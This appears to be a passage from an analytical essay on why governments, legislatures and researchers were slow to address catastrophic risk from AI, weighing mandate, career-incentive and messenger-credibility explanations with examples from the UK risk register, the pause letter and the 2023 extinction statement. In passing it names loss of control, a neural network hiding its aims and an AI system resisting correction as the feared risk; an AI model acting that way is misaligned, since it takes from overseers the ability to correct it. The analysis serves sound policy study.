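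This method works well for floods but poorly for distant catastrophes, mainly because it looks only two years ahead. Suppose a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening in the next 50 years. If that chance is spread evenly, it is about 0.4 percent for any two years, or 25 times smaller, which lowers the likelihood score by about 1.4 points. If the disaster cannot happen for ten years, its two-year likelihood is zero and it does not belong on the list, even if preparing for it would take ten years. The impact score cannot make up for this because it stops at five, so an event that killed everyone would score no higher than any other event at the top of the scale.

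Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of the assessment, defended the short horizon by arguing that longer ones bring more uncertainty. But Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Lords, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

The "reasonable worst case" leaves out the most extreme outcomes, because officials choose it from somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. They also need a basis for calling a scenario reasonable, and the obvious one is experience. The coronaviruses that caused SARS and MERS had infected very few people in Britain, and the 2017 public version of the register listed a toll of up to 100 deaths for new infectious diseases of that sort. Opening a debate in the House of Lords (2023), the chair of the committee that wrote the 2021 report put the deaths from Covid-19 at some 211,000.

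The public risk registers of 2008 and 2010 omitted volcanoes, although Iceland's erupt often. In April 2010, Eyjafjallajökull erupted, and its ash closed 300 airports and cost airlines $1.7 billion. The register later included volcanoes, but in 2020 it still focused on eruptions in Iceland.

Livermore's *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) finds that the cost-benefit analysis US agencies apply to car safety or air quality has largely left out catastrophic risk, mainly because of procedure rather than any limit of the method. Agencies usually do this analysis when they propose a major rule, so it seldom covers a danger that nobody is trying to regulate.

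### What witnesses told the Lords

At a Lords committee session on technology in January 2021, Stephen Cave, who directed a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, said that the register reduced digital technology to cyberattacks and disinformation (House of Lords, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). He asked the committee to imagine its predecessors assessing the steam engine 200 years earlier. They might have made rules about exploding boilers and hands caught in gears, he said, but missed industrialised warfare, the growth of cities and the rise of communism and fascism. He suggested starting from outcomes to avoid, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and asking every department how technology might contribute to them.

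Simon Beard, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), said that the assessment gave a lot of attention to attacks, some to accidents and very little to risks that build up across a whole system. Beard also said that the Ministry of Defence assessed new technologies when it bought them, but only under current conditions, without considering the technologies they would have to work alongside 10 or 30 years later.

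Most of the session was nevertheless about familiar dangers, including cyberattacks, disinformation and the loss of public trust. The journalist John Thornhill mentioned existential risk from AI only as an example of something experts disagree about. The committee had asked for evidence on extreme risks, one of its members was Martin Rees, a co-founder of CSER, and two witnesses ran or worked at research centres concerned with the long-term future of AI. Loss of control still hardly came up, so the structure of government departments cannot be the whole reason it received so little attention.

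The committee's report made several recommendations that would have made room for such a risk:

- Assess risks over five years, update them annually, and add a 15-year assessment for those that are slow, unlikely or especially serious.
- Write several scenarios for a risk that could take different forms.
- Score the country's vulnerability to each risk as well as its likelihood.
- Create an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer, with the power to audit departments.

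It mainly recommended general resilience, which meant preparing the country for consequences that many disasters share, such as power cuts, without trying to predict each cause. That would help after an AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid, but it would help much less with loss of control, where the fear is that people could not recover afterwards.

Some of this happened in the public register of August 2023, which used a five-year horizon for accidents and natural hazards but kept two years for malicious acts. It also listed AI among long-term "chronic" risks for the first time, but its examples were misinformation and reduced economic competitiveness.

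### The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment

A legislature can make up for divided departments by having its own staff study questions that cross their boundaries. Congress set up such a staff in 1972, called the Office of Technology Assessment. Committees asked for studies, and a board with equal numbers from each party decided which to approve. The office's analysts worked with outside experts, often for a year or more, and set out policy options without recommending one. The office produced about 750 studies before a new Republican majority stopped its funding in 1995 as part of a cut to Congress's own budget. Critics had also complained that its reports were slow and duplicated other bodies' work.

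When Joy published his warning in 2000, Congress therefore had no office of its own responsible for examining it. Congress could still commission outside studies, as it did from the National Research Council, but those who asked a question had less control over whether anyone answered it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, began doing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019.

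The closure probably deprived Congress of technical knowledge and some years of preparation, but there is little reason to think that the office would have raised the alarm by itself. It studied what committees requested, and in 2000 hardly any members were asking about superintelligence. When it examined AI in a 1985 report on information technology, it focused on the state of research and how to support it. Britain's Parliament has had a similar office since 1989, yet the Lords were still complaining in 2021 that government neglected long-term risks.

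### Is a mandate only an excuse?

Institutions often stretch their mandates when they want to. In 2001 NATO invoked its collective defence clause for the first time, in response to a terrorist attack, although its founders had been thinking of a Soviet invasion. In 2008 the US Federal Reserve used an emergency power from the 1930s to help rescue Bear Stearns, an investment bank it did not supervise. The UN Security Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security in 2014. The White House took a similar approach to AI in October 2023, when it used a law from the Korean War to make companies report on their most powerful models.

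But in the first three cases, people were already dying or a bank was already failing. Officials may keep to their mandates before a disaster and go beyond them once it arrives, which is too late if nobody can undo the damage. The millennium bug is a better example for the objection. Many computers stored years as two digits and might have failed on 1 January 2000. The problem was global and unprecedented, but governments appointed people to deal with it and spent heavily beforehand. They also had a fixed date and a fault that any programmer could find, so it seems governments can act without a mandate if the evidence is strong enough. To that extent, the mandate explanation depends on the view that institutions were waiting for evidence.

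A mandate also does not ensure that a government prepares for a risk. The British government ranked pandemic influenza among its highest-priority risks from 2010 and gave it a lead department. In 2016 it ran a large exercise, Cygnus, and concluded that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. The government had still not acted on the main lessons when Covid-19 arrived. Part of the problem was that responsibility was too narrow, since the Department for Education had no specific policy for a pandemic. But Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, told the Lords that even a dedicated minister for such risks would be short of money, because no such minister could make the Treasury pay for "something that is not happening". This is Posner's argument about incentives, and it would apply no matter who was responsible for the risk.

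The mandate view is therefore better at explaining which part of the problem each institution took up than why nobody with the power to create a new mandate created one.

### What the view predicts

If mandates were the obstacle, the institutions with the broadest mandates would likely have spoken first. Popes can teach on almost any moral question, and the UN can discuss almost anything, though it relies on its member states to act. Each institution would also likely have described the risk in terms it already used. Defence advisers, for example, would have written about reliable weapons and human command.

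The British register of 2023 fits the prediction about translation, and academics also translate the risk into terms their own fields use. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticizes computer scientists for treating safety as a property of an AI model. Dobbe's own field, system safety, has studied accidents in software-controlled systems for decades and treats safety as a property of the whole arrangement of machines, operators and managers. Researchers in each field have found the part of the problem they already knew how to study. Translation can be useful, since system safety may have methods that AI developers lack, but it may leave out the possibility that the AI system itself resists correction.

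CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* quotes the British government's first national AI strategy, published in September 2021, as taking the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. This was only a mention, but it named the risk directly. Its date, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, counts against the idea that officials were simply waiting for evidence. The mention fits the mandate view in one respect, because the strategy came from the part of government responsible for AI.

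Legislatures are the hardest case for the prediction. They have the broadest mandates, with the power to make law on nearly anything, so they should have been among the first to act. Defenders of the mandate view can rightly reply that legislatures do most of their work through committees with narrow remits, and this may be why superhuman AI first entered American law through a bill on nanotechnology. But if a broad mandate explains early action and its division into committees explains delay, the view fits any result. Its defenders have to say in advance which committees should have acted, and the most likely are those already responsible for science and technology.

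## The view that careers punished those who spoke

According to the career view, many insiders took catastrophic AI risk seriously in private but said little in public because of career incentives, the effects that taking a position has on someone's hiring, promotion, funding, reputation or re-election. As a result, less concern reached institutions than their own members felt, and a broad mandate did not help if the people who held it avoided the subject.

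The view is that speaking about catastrophic AI risk harmed people's careers, and that many people had concerns to voice. Evidence of punishment is not enough to establish the second claim, because a profession can punish an opinion that hardly anybody in it holds.

### What each person stood to lose

Junior researchers depend on older colleagues, who review their papers, sit on hiring committees and advise the bodies that award grants. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an early-career researcher who avoids an important topic because the community seems not to value it and reviewers would probably reject the paper. This can happen without anyone punishing the researcher, who is acting on a guess about what colleagues think that may be wrong.

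Civil servants have more to fear from raising a false alarm than from failing to warn of a real danger. Colleagues will remember an official who wasted public money by pressing for action on a danger that never arrived, whereas one who said nothing about a real danger shares the blame with everyone else who kept quiet. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought investors were in a similar position, since failing conventionally was better for their reputations than succeeding unconventionally.

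Politicians already have little reason to guard against rare disasters because their terms are short, and they also risk looking foolish. *Facing ai extinction* (Krueger, 2023) describes a White House press conference where someone asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not help laughing.

It is hard to say how much this mattered in government. Later in 2023 the same White House ordered companies to report on their most powerful models. Brad Sherman, who had asked about superhuman AI in Congress in 2003, kept winning re-election for the next two decades. British officials put a sentence about "non-aligned" AGI into the national AI strategy of 2021, although the strategy had no individual author who could be ridiculed for it.

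### Hiding a view that others share

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misstating one's views under social pressure. Kuran used it in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. People who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. Their silence makes the opposition look weaker than it is, so each of them overestimates how many others support the government. A government that seems unshakeable can then collapse after a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell later in 1989, and Kuran explained their fall the same way.

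In AI, the equivalent would be a worried researcher who goes to a conference, hears nobody mention the danger, and concludes that nobody else is worried. The researcher then says nothing, which gives everyone else a little more reason to conclude the same.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) showed how much a group's behavior can depend on one person. In its model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. The main example is a riot, but the model covers any act that becomes safer as more people do it. Teachers without tenure, for instance, probably have higher thresholds for going on strike than teachers with tenure.

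Suppose 100 researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The researcher with a threshold of 0 speaks out whatever anyone else does. That one speaker is enough for the researcher with a threshold of 1, two speakers are enough for the one with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

If the researcher whose threshold is 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first researcher would still speak, but nobody would be willing to speak second, and the other 99 would stay silent. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) adds a more extreme case, in which everyone would speak if just one other person did, but all stay silent because nobody is willing to go first.

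| Thresholds of 100 researchers | Average threshold | Number who end up speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 49.51 | 1 |
| 1 for everyone | 1 | 0 |

More generally, let F(x) be the share of the group whose thresholds are x or lower, and let r be the share speaking now. At the next step the share speaking will be F(r), and it stops growing when F(r) = r. Colleagues can see r but not F, so a group that is one person away from speaking looks just like a group that will never speak. If one of the two researchers with a threshold of 2 gets tenure and their threshold falls to 1, the number of speakers goes from 1 to 100, and observers will look for a much bigger cause.

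The result also holds when thresholds are less evenly spaced. In another of Granovetter's examples, they follow a bell curve with an average of 25. Only about six people end up acting if the standard deviation, a measure of the thresholds' spread, is 12.2, but practically everyone does if it is 12.3.

But real people are less predictable than this, and Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness makes a group much less fragile. In their model, a person sometimes speaks too early or stays silent when expected to speak. In one of their main settings, someone waiting for two others has about a 45 percent chance, at each step, of speaking after only one has, so somebody soon speaks in the missing person's place. One missing person is therefore a poor explanation for twenty years of quiet, which would require most people to have high thresholds.

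A high threshold can come from disbelief as well as fear, since someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will not warn about it however many colleagues do. The model takes thresholds as given, so it cannot be used to tell which was the cause. Granovetter warned that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Neither researchers' silence before 2023 nor the speed with which many of them spoke up that year proves whether they had privately agreed that the danger was real.

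### Twelve years of arguing

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, has written the most detailed account of raising the subject from inside the field. He arrived in Montreal as a master's student in 2013, already worried about human extinction. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, he expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or "hadn't really thought about it", and he found that it was mostly the last.

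Krueger kept quiet at first. One evening over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI, and Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth". Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. After *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, one of his supervisors, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, played down the danger on Canadian radio and sent the interview to the research group's mailing list. Krueger objected, and the discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. By Krueger's account, almost everyone he spoke to in those years mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering.

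Krueger later told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that extinction had been "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it". He thought this had set back public discussion by years.

This is good evidence that speaking up was unpleasant, especially the emails, which were written at the time. It is much weaker evidence that people privately agreed, because those who had not thought about the question had no opinion to hide. Bengio, who now campaigns on the danger, argued against a student in front of the whole group, which looks like sincere disagreement. Career incentives may still explain why so few people had thought about the question, since a researcher gains little by studying something that reviewers consider science fiction. But that differs from Kuran's mechanism, in which people already hold the opinions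 they reveal when they suddenly stop being afraid.

Krueger also did well afterwards. Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, introduces him as a former Cambridge professor who spent six months helping to establish Britain's AI Safety Institute. His success does not show that speaking was safe, because researchers who gave up and left the field are harder to find. He also has a stake in the issue, having since founded a non-profit organisation, Evitable, which he discussed in an interview on the podcast For Humanity.

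An earlier paper treats the difficulty of talking about the risk as a danger in itself. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call it discourse impairment, meaning that people and institutions fail to assess and deal with existential risks from AI because they have trouble communicating about them. They describe four ways it could happen:

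- Too many false alarms make people stop listening.
- The subject becomes attached to a political party or ideology, as climate change has in the United States.
- Researchers come to see the details as too dangerous to share.
- The subject reminds everyone of films.

Critch and Krueger cite research suggesting that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist, which is the closest their paper comes to the claim about careers. The paper also gives a reason not to measure concern by counting publications. Most work relevant to extinction also applies to smaller safety problems, and researchers tend to justify it by those problems because they are more concrete, so some people may have worked on the danger for years without naming it.

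### Private views against public ones

The best test of hidden agreement is a survey that Michael and colleagues ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. They asked 327 active researchers in natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language, whether they agreed with various statements and what share of their colleagues would agree. If researchers were hiding a common worry, their guesses about how many colleagues shared it should have been much too low.

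In the survey, 58 percent of researchers said that AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for the field, and they guessed their colleagues' views on this fairly accurately. They were less accurate on another question, guessing that 47 percent of colleagues thought bigger versions of existing methods could solve practically any problem in the field, when only 17 percent did. Some 36 percent of respondents also thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

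The survey reached only about 5 percent of its target researchers, many of them through Twitter. People with no idea what their colleagues think tend to guess near the middle, and such guesses look accurate whenever the true figure is close to half. The survey also had no question about whether respondents would repeat their answers in a job interview. Even so, researchers who believe that half their colleagues share a concern do not think they are alone, so Kuran's theory fits this field badly in 2022. It might have fitted better in 2012, but nobody ran the survey then.

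Sometimes people's public position was more alarmed than their private one. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec wrote to early signatories of the March 2023 letter that called for a pause in AI development. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter warned of, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. The sample is small and self-selected, but it shows that a signature is weak evidence of private belief. One signatory, Peter Reiner, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, which is how a public statement would work in Granovetter's model.

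Other evidence points to sincere disbelief. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. People who were merely hiding their agreement would have less reason to develop a rival account of how AI works, though the paper warns that stated reasoning may differ from private reasoning. A clearer case is the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who recalls in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that he represented Google at an OpenAI dinner about its early language model GPT-2 and went there to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He now thinks he was right about GPT-2 for the wrong reasons.

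### When speaking began to pay

From the mid-2010s, worrying about AI could also help a career. Philanthropists offered grants for safety research, and AI companies hired people to do it. Krueger remembers that by about 2016 other researchers had mostly stopped mocking AI risk and would politely change the subject instead. *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) is a keynote talk on the risks of language models that Carlini gave to a conference of the people who build them.

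These rewards complicate the career view because they give some people a reason to exaggerate their concern. They also let worried researchers move to places where colleagues shared the worry, which would have left a larger share of sincere sceptics in the rest of the field.

By 2026 insiders were stating their views openly. In September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team there, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views and that many people thought Hubinger's was a blunder or a marketing trick. Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk had given similar figures in public for years, but most people had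 not heard them.

### Telling silence from disbelief

Memories collected now will not settle the matter. *Ronald Reagan tells a joke about buying a car*, a summary of Kuran's work on 1989, points out that people who join a growing movement late tend to claim they belonged to it all along. Researchers who now say they were always worried may be doing the same.

A list experiment would be better for measuring present views. The surveyor gives half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "AI could plausibly cause human extinction". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to admit to any particular one. If the two groups average 2.1 and 2.5, about 40 percent agree with the sensitive statement. If only 25 percent agree when asked directly under their own names, roughly 15 percent are hiding their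 view.

The most useful evidence about the past would come from people whose careers became less vulnerable. If fear had kept them quiet, professors should have started to speak soon after getting tenure, and officials soon after retiring. Neither change would have made a difference if they did not believe in the danger. Stuart Russell, a senior professor at Berkeley, began to speak publicly around 2013, but most other tenured professors did not. Because tenure does not protect grants or reputation, their silence is only weak evidence against the view that fear kept them quiet.

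The House of Lords is a better comparison, since most of its members sit for life and never face an election. Yet loss of control over AI hardly came up when one of its committees held a session on technology in January 2021, and members' fear for their careers is unlikely to be the reason.

Private documents from before 2022, such as the Montreal emails, would be better evidence than any of this. Others include referees' reports, the minutes of hiring committees and officials' notes to ministers, most of which are still closed. Britain normally opens its government files after about 20 years, so what its officials privately thought of *Superintelligence* may not be known until the mid-2030s.

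## The view that institutions judge a warning by who gives it

Most AI experts said nothing in public about catastrophic risk before 2023, whether from fear or disbelief, so officials heard about it mainly from people outside the field. On this view, that is why officials paid it little attention. The core argument hardly changed between 2002 and 2023, but institutions started to listen once people with the right standing were making it.

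A minister cannot easily check whether a neural network might learn to hide its aims. Asking an adviser only helps if the minister can tell which adviser to trust. Officials therefore fall back on credibility signals, features of a warning's source that outsiders can judge when they cannot judge the content. Four of them matter here:

- Credentials: the person has done work in the relevant subject that other experts respect.
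- Independence: the person gains nothing if people believe the warning.
- Personal cost: the person gave up money, a job or a reputation in order to speak.
- Agreement among rivals: people who normally compete or quarrel give the same warning, so they are less likely to share a hidden motive.

A warning from a credible source can still be wrong. Someone who resigns in protest is probably sincere but may still be mistaken. Credentials and independence are also hard to combine in AI, because the people who know the newest systems best usually work for the companies that sell them.

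### The same words from different people

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much the source can matter. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI poses a serious danger, which is odds of 1 to 19. When somebody gives a warning, the official should multiply those odds by the chance that this person would give it if the danger were real, divided by the chance that they would give it if the danger were not real.

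An outsider who raises money to prevent the danger would probably warn people in either case, say with a 90 percent chance if the danger is real and 75 percent if it is not. The ratio is 1.2, so the warning raises the official's belief only from 5 percent to about 6. The same warning might instead come from a leading expert who has to resign and disown part of a life's work to give it. Few experts would do that even if the danger were real, say 30 percent, but hardly any would if it were not, say 2 percent. The ratio is then 15, and the warning raises the official's belief from 5 percent to 44.

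| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Official's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who raises money on the issue | 90% | 75% | 6% |
| Company head who might profit from it | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Expert who gives something up | 30% | 2% | 44% |

These numbers are invented, but if they were right, a second expert of the same kind would raise the official's belief to 92 percent, provided the two had reached their conclusions separately. If one had persuaded the other, the second warning would add much less.

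An expert's silence is also evidence. One expert who says nothing lowers the official's belief slightly, and ten who independently say nothing lower it from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent. An official who heard from one outsider in 2010 and from no leading computer scientist therefore had some reason to worry less. But this reasoning assumes that the experts had thought about the question and felt free to answer it, which David Krueger's account of his years in Montreal gives reason to doubt.

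### The early messengers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the best-known organisation working on the danger, was self-taught and had no degree. He published much of his work online, and the forum LessWrong grew out of his posts. Ray Kurzweil was a successful inventor, but he also forecast that people would soon be able to live indefinitely. Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science, but he was better known as a science fiction novelist. Bostrom had good academic credentials, but in philosophy. Anyone who described the danger also faced a public used to thinking of it as entertainment because of the *Terminator* films.

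Famous people from other fields drew more attention but did not solve this problem. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned, with Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all", in a passage quoted by Brookings. Russell had the right credential, having co-written the standard AI textbook, but Hawking was the one people knew. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, reportedly compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. An official who judged Hawking and Ng by their credentials in AI would have sided with Ng.

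Elon Musk had a different weakness as a source of warnings. He had credentials as an entrepreneur, but he also had money in the industry, having helped to found OpenAI in 2015.

### The pause letter

The first large public warning after ChatGPT's release was an open letter published at the end of March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others. More than 1,500 professors signed within days, and Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, put the total a year later at over 30,000 signatories.

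The letter's credibility was mixed. Someone shared it before its planned release, and pranksters added false signatures. Musk signed, and news outlets then reported that he was backing a rival to ChatGPT. Executives of the major AI companies did not sign. Most of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec heard from did not share the worst fears expressed in it.

The exchange on 30 March in which the White House press secretary laughed allows a small, unplanned comparison of responses to two warnings from different sources. *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) shows that a reporter first asked about the letter, which he attributed to a thousand of the world's smartest people. Jean-Pierre answered soberly that the government had a "comprehensive process" under way. The reporter then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the new name of Yudkowsky's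 organisation, who had said that everyone on Earth would die. People in the room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies the expert as Yudkowsky.

The two questions came seconds apart, so the evidence about AI was the same for both. But the warnings themselves differed, not only the people who gave them. Yudkowsky thought the letter understated the problem and wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new models. A Nobel laureate who predicted everyone's death might also have been laughed at.

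### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google. Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, when most of the field had given up on them, and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". He was shocked that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. For 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed that brains were better than the machines he was building, but he no longer believed this.

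Hinton left Google partly because he thought anyone who works for an organisation censors themselves. He also wanted to praise Google's conduct, and thought this would be "much more credible if I'm not there". He gave up less by leaving than it might seem, since he was 75, found the technical work harder than before, and had sold a company to Google for $44 million in 2012.

Hinton's greater sacrifice was to admit that the work that made him famous might be dangerous, though journalists exaggerated even this. Prakash (2023) reported in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* that Hinton regretted his life's work, but Hinton told Lazarus that he didn't really have regrets. The BBC similarly reported in a headline that Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton, felt "lost" over his life's work, but Bengio replied that he had never said so.

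Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* describes how his view changed. He read Russell's book on losing control of AI before it came out in 2019. He understood the argument, but thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and carried on with his research. When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its failures. After GPT-4, he cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He signed the pause letter, and later chaired an international scientific report on AI safety and took a role at the United Nations.

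Russell had excellent credentials and no product to sell, but Bengio changed course because of a chatbot rather than Russell's book. Bengio could judge the chatbot for himself, which most officials could not do.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to make reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "a global priority", as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the sentence was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. This was the obvious remedy if researchers had been hiding a shared concern.

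Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, counted more than 350 signatories the day after the AI extinction statement was released. They included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of three competing companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors at Chinese universities and an American congressman also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not. Officials who wanted an equally distinguished sceptic could turn to Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and thought the fear misplaced.

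The pause letter had called for companies to stop something, and the leading ones did not sign. The May statement called for no particular action, so company heads could sign it while giving up little. It was therefore better evidence that rivals agreed than that anyone was willing to make a sacrifice.

### How officials reacted

Officials responded within a day or two. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had met the heads of the same three companies the week before. He shared the statement online and said that the government was looking at it "very carefully", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. In Washington, a reporter asked whether the National Security Council took the warning seriously. Its spokesman, John Kirby, replied, "Yes, we're taking this extremely seriously" (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*,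 31 May 2023). The transcript records no laughter this time, but Jean-Pierre had also said in March that the government was taking AI "very seriously", so the change was more in tone than in position.

The next day President Biden told graduating air force cadets that he had met eight leading AI scientists. Musto (2023) reports in *Biden says artificial intelligence scientists worried about tech overtaking human thinking* that Biden described some of them as very worried.

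By the autumn, leaders were giving the source of the warning as a reason to act. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the G20 in September that it was "telling that even the makers and inventors of AI" wanted regulation (*Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*, 2023). A few days later, she cited the extinction statement in her annual address and proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change (ANSA, 2023). Sunak quoted the statement in full shortly before the Bletchley summit (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He said some experts thought the danger would never arise, but leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers warned of it.

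This is the most direct evidence for the messenger view, because two heads of large institutions said that the source of the warning had influenced them. It is not conclusive, since a politician who has already decided to act will naturally quote the most impressive people who agree.

### Warnings as marketing

Sunak and von der Leyen treated the warnings as admissions against the developers' own interest, but critics think the warnings served that interest. On the day the statement came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) reported the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's suspicion that the campaign was linked to company heads' calls for regulation. Social media companies had earlier asked for rules and then gained a say in writing them. The newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that talk of an apocalypse also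 advertises a product by making it sound immensely powerful.

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the fullest version of this case in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch. In December 1953, the heads of American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence that smoking was harmful by calling for more research. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies found a new method, drawing attention away from documented harms by talking about enormous future ones. Even the nuclear industry, which really can cause catastrophes, always played down that danger.

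Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In early 2023, before the warnings, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which dealt with present problems such as discrimination. In her September address, von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. A few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the companies needed a secret plan, and thinks they probably just noticed that talk of extinction worked in their favor.

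Some of his details are weaker than his argument. He says that none of the executives who called for a moratorium kept to it, but executives of the leading AI companies had not called for one. He also says that earlier American and European documents never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. This fairly describes official priorities, but Britain's 2021 strategy had already named "non-aligned" AGI as a risk.

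The usual reply is that many signatories had no AI product to sell. They include the climate writer Bill McKibben, the climate scientist Alan Robock, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief. The warnings also began before the companies existed. Good wrote in 1965 and Vinge in 1993, while DeepMind was founded in 2010 and Anthropic in 2021. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

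That is a good answer to the charge that companies invented the danger, but a poor one to the charge that they made use of it, since a company can profit from someone else's sincere and possibly true warning. A sensible official would give the company heads' signatures little weight and look at who else signed. McKibben and Tribe were independent but knew little about machine learning. Hinton, Bengio and Russell had both independence and expertise, at least by the end of May, and most of the statement's credibility comes from them.

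### Separating the messenger from the evidence

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the extinction statement came out six months later. GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google came in between, so an institution that began to take the risk seriously in June 2023 could have been responding to any of them. Hinton and Bengio had also changed their minds because of the new systems. The evidence may have persuaded the experts, who then persuaded officials, in which case the evidence and the experts' standing each explain part of the change.

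Before 2022, a few people with the right credentials warned about AI risk while the evidence was still weak. Russell did so from about 2013, and AI researchers signed the open letter of January 2015. Governments did very little in response. This counts against the idea that credentials alone are enough to get a warning taken seriously, although there were few such people and others, like Ng, contradicted them.

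In April 2023, after the pause letter but before Hinton spoke out, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act published *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They wrote that recent advances and public access to powerful AI had "prompted us to pause and reflect". They shared some of the letter's concerns but rejected its "more alarmist statements". By their own account, the technology had influenced them more than the signatories had, though they said so only in response to the letter.

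The British government offers better evidence that the messenger matters. At the end of March 2023, after GPT-4's release, it published a plan to leave AI to existing regulators. By late October, Sunak was quoting the statement on extinction risk from AI and setting up an AI Safety Institute. No company had released a clearly more capable model in between, but Hinton, Bengio and the company heads had all publicly warned about the risk. But officials had probably drafted most of the March plan before GPT-4 came out, and they may have just needed a few months to understand what it could do.

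The incidents of 2026 changed the evidence, while the famous people giving the warnings stayed the same. Institutions that took up the risk only after the July break-in at Hugging Face were probably not waiting for a more distinguished person to warn them. Institutions with their own technical staff should also care less about who gives a warning, because they can test the models themselves.

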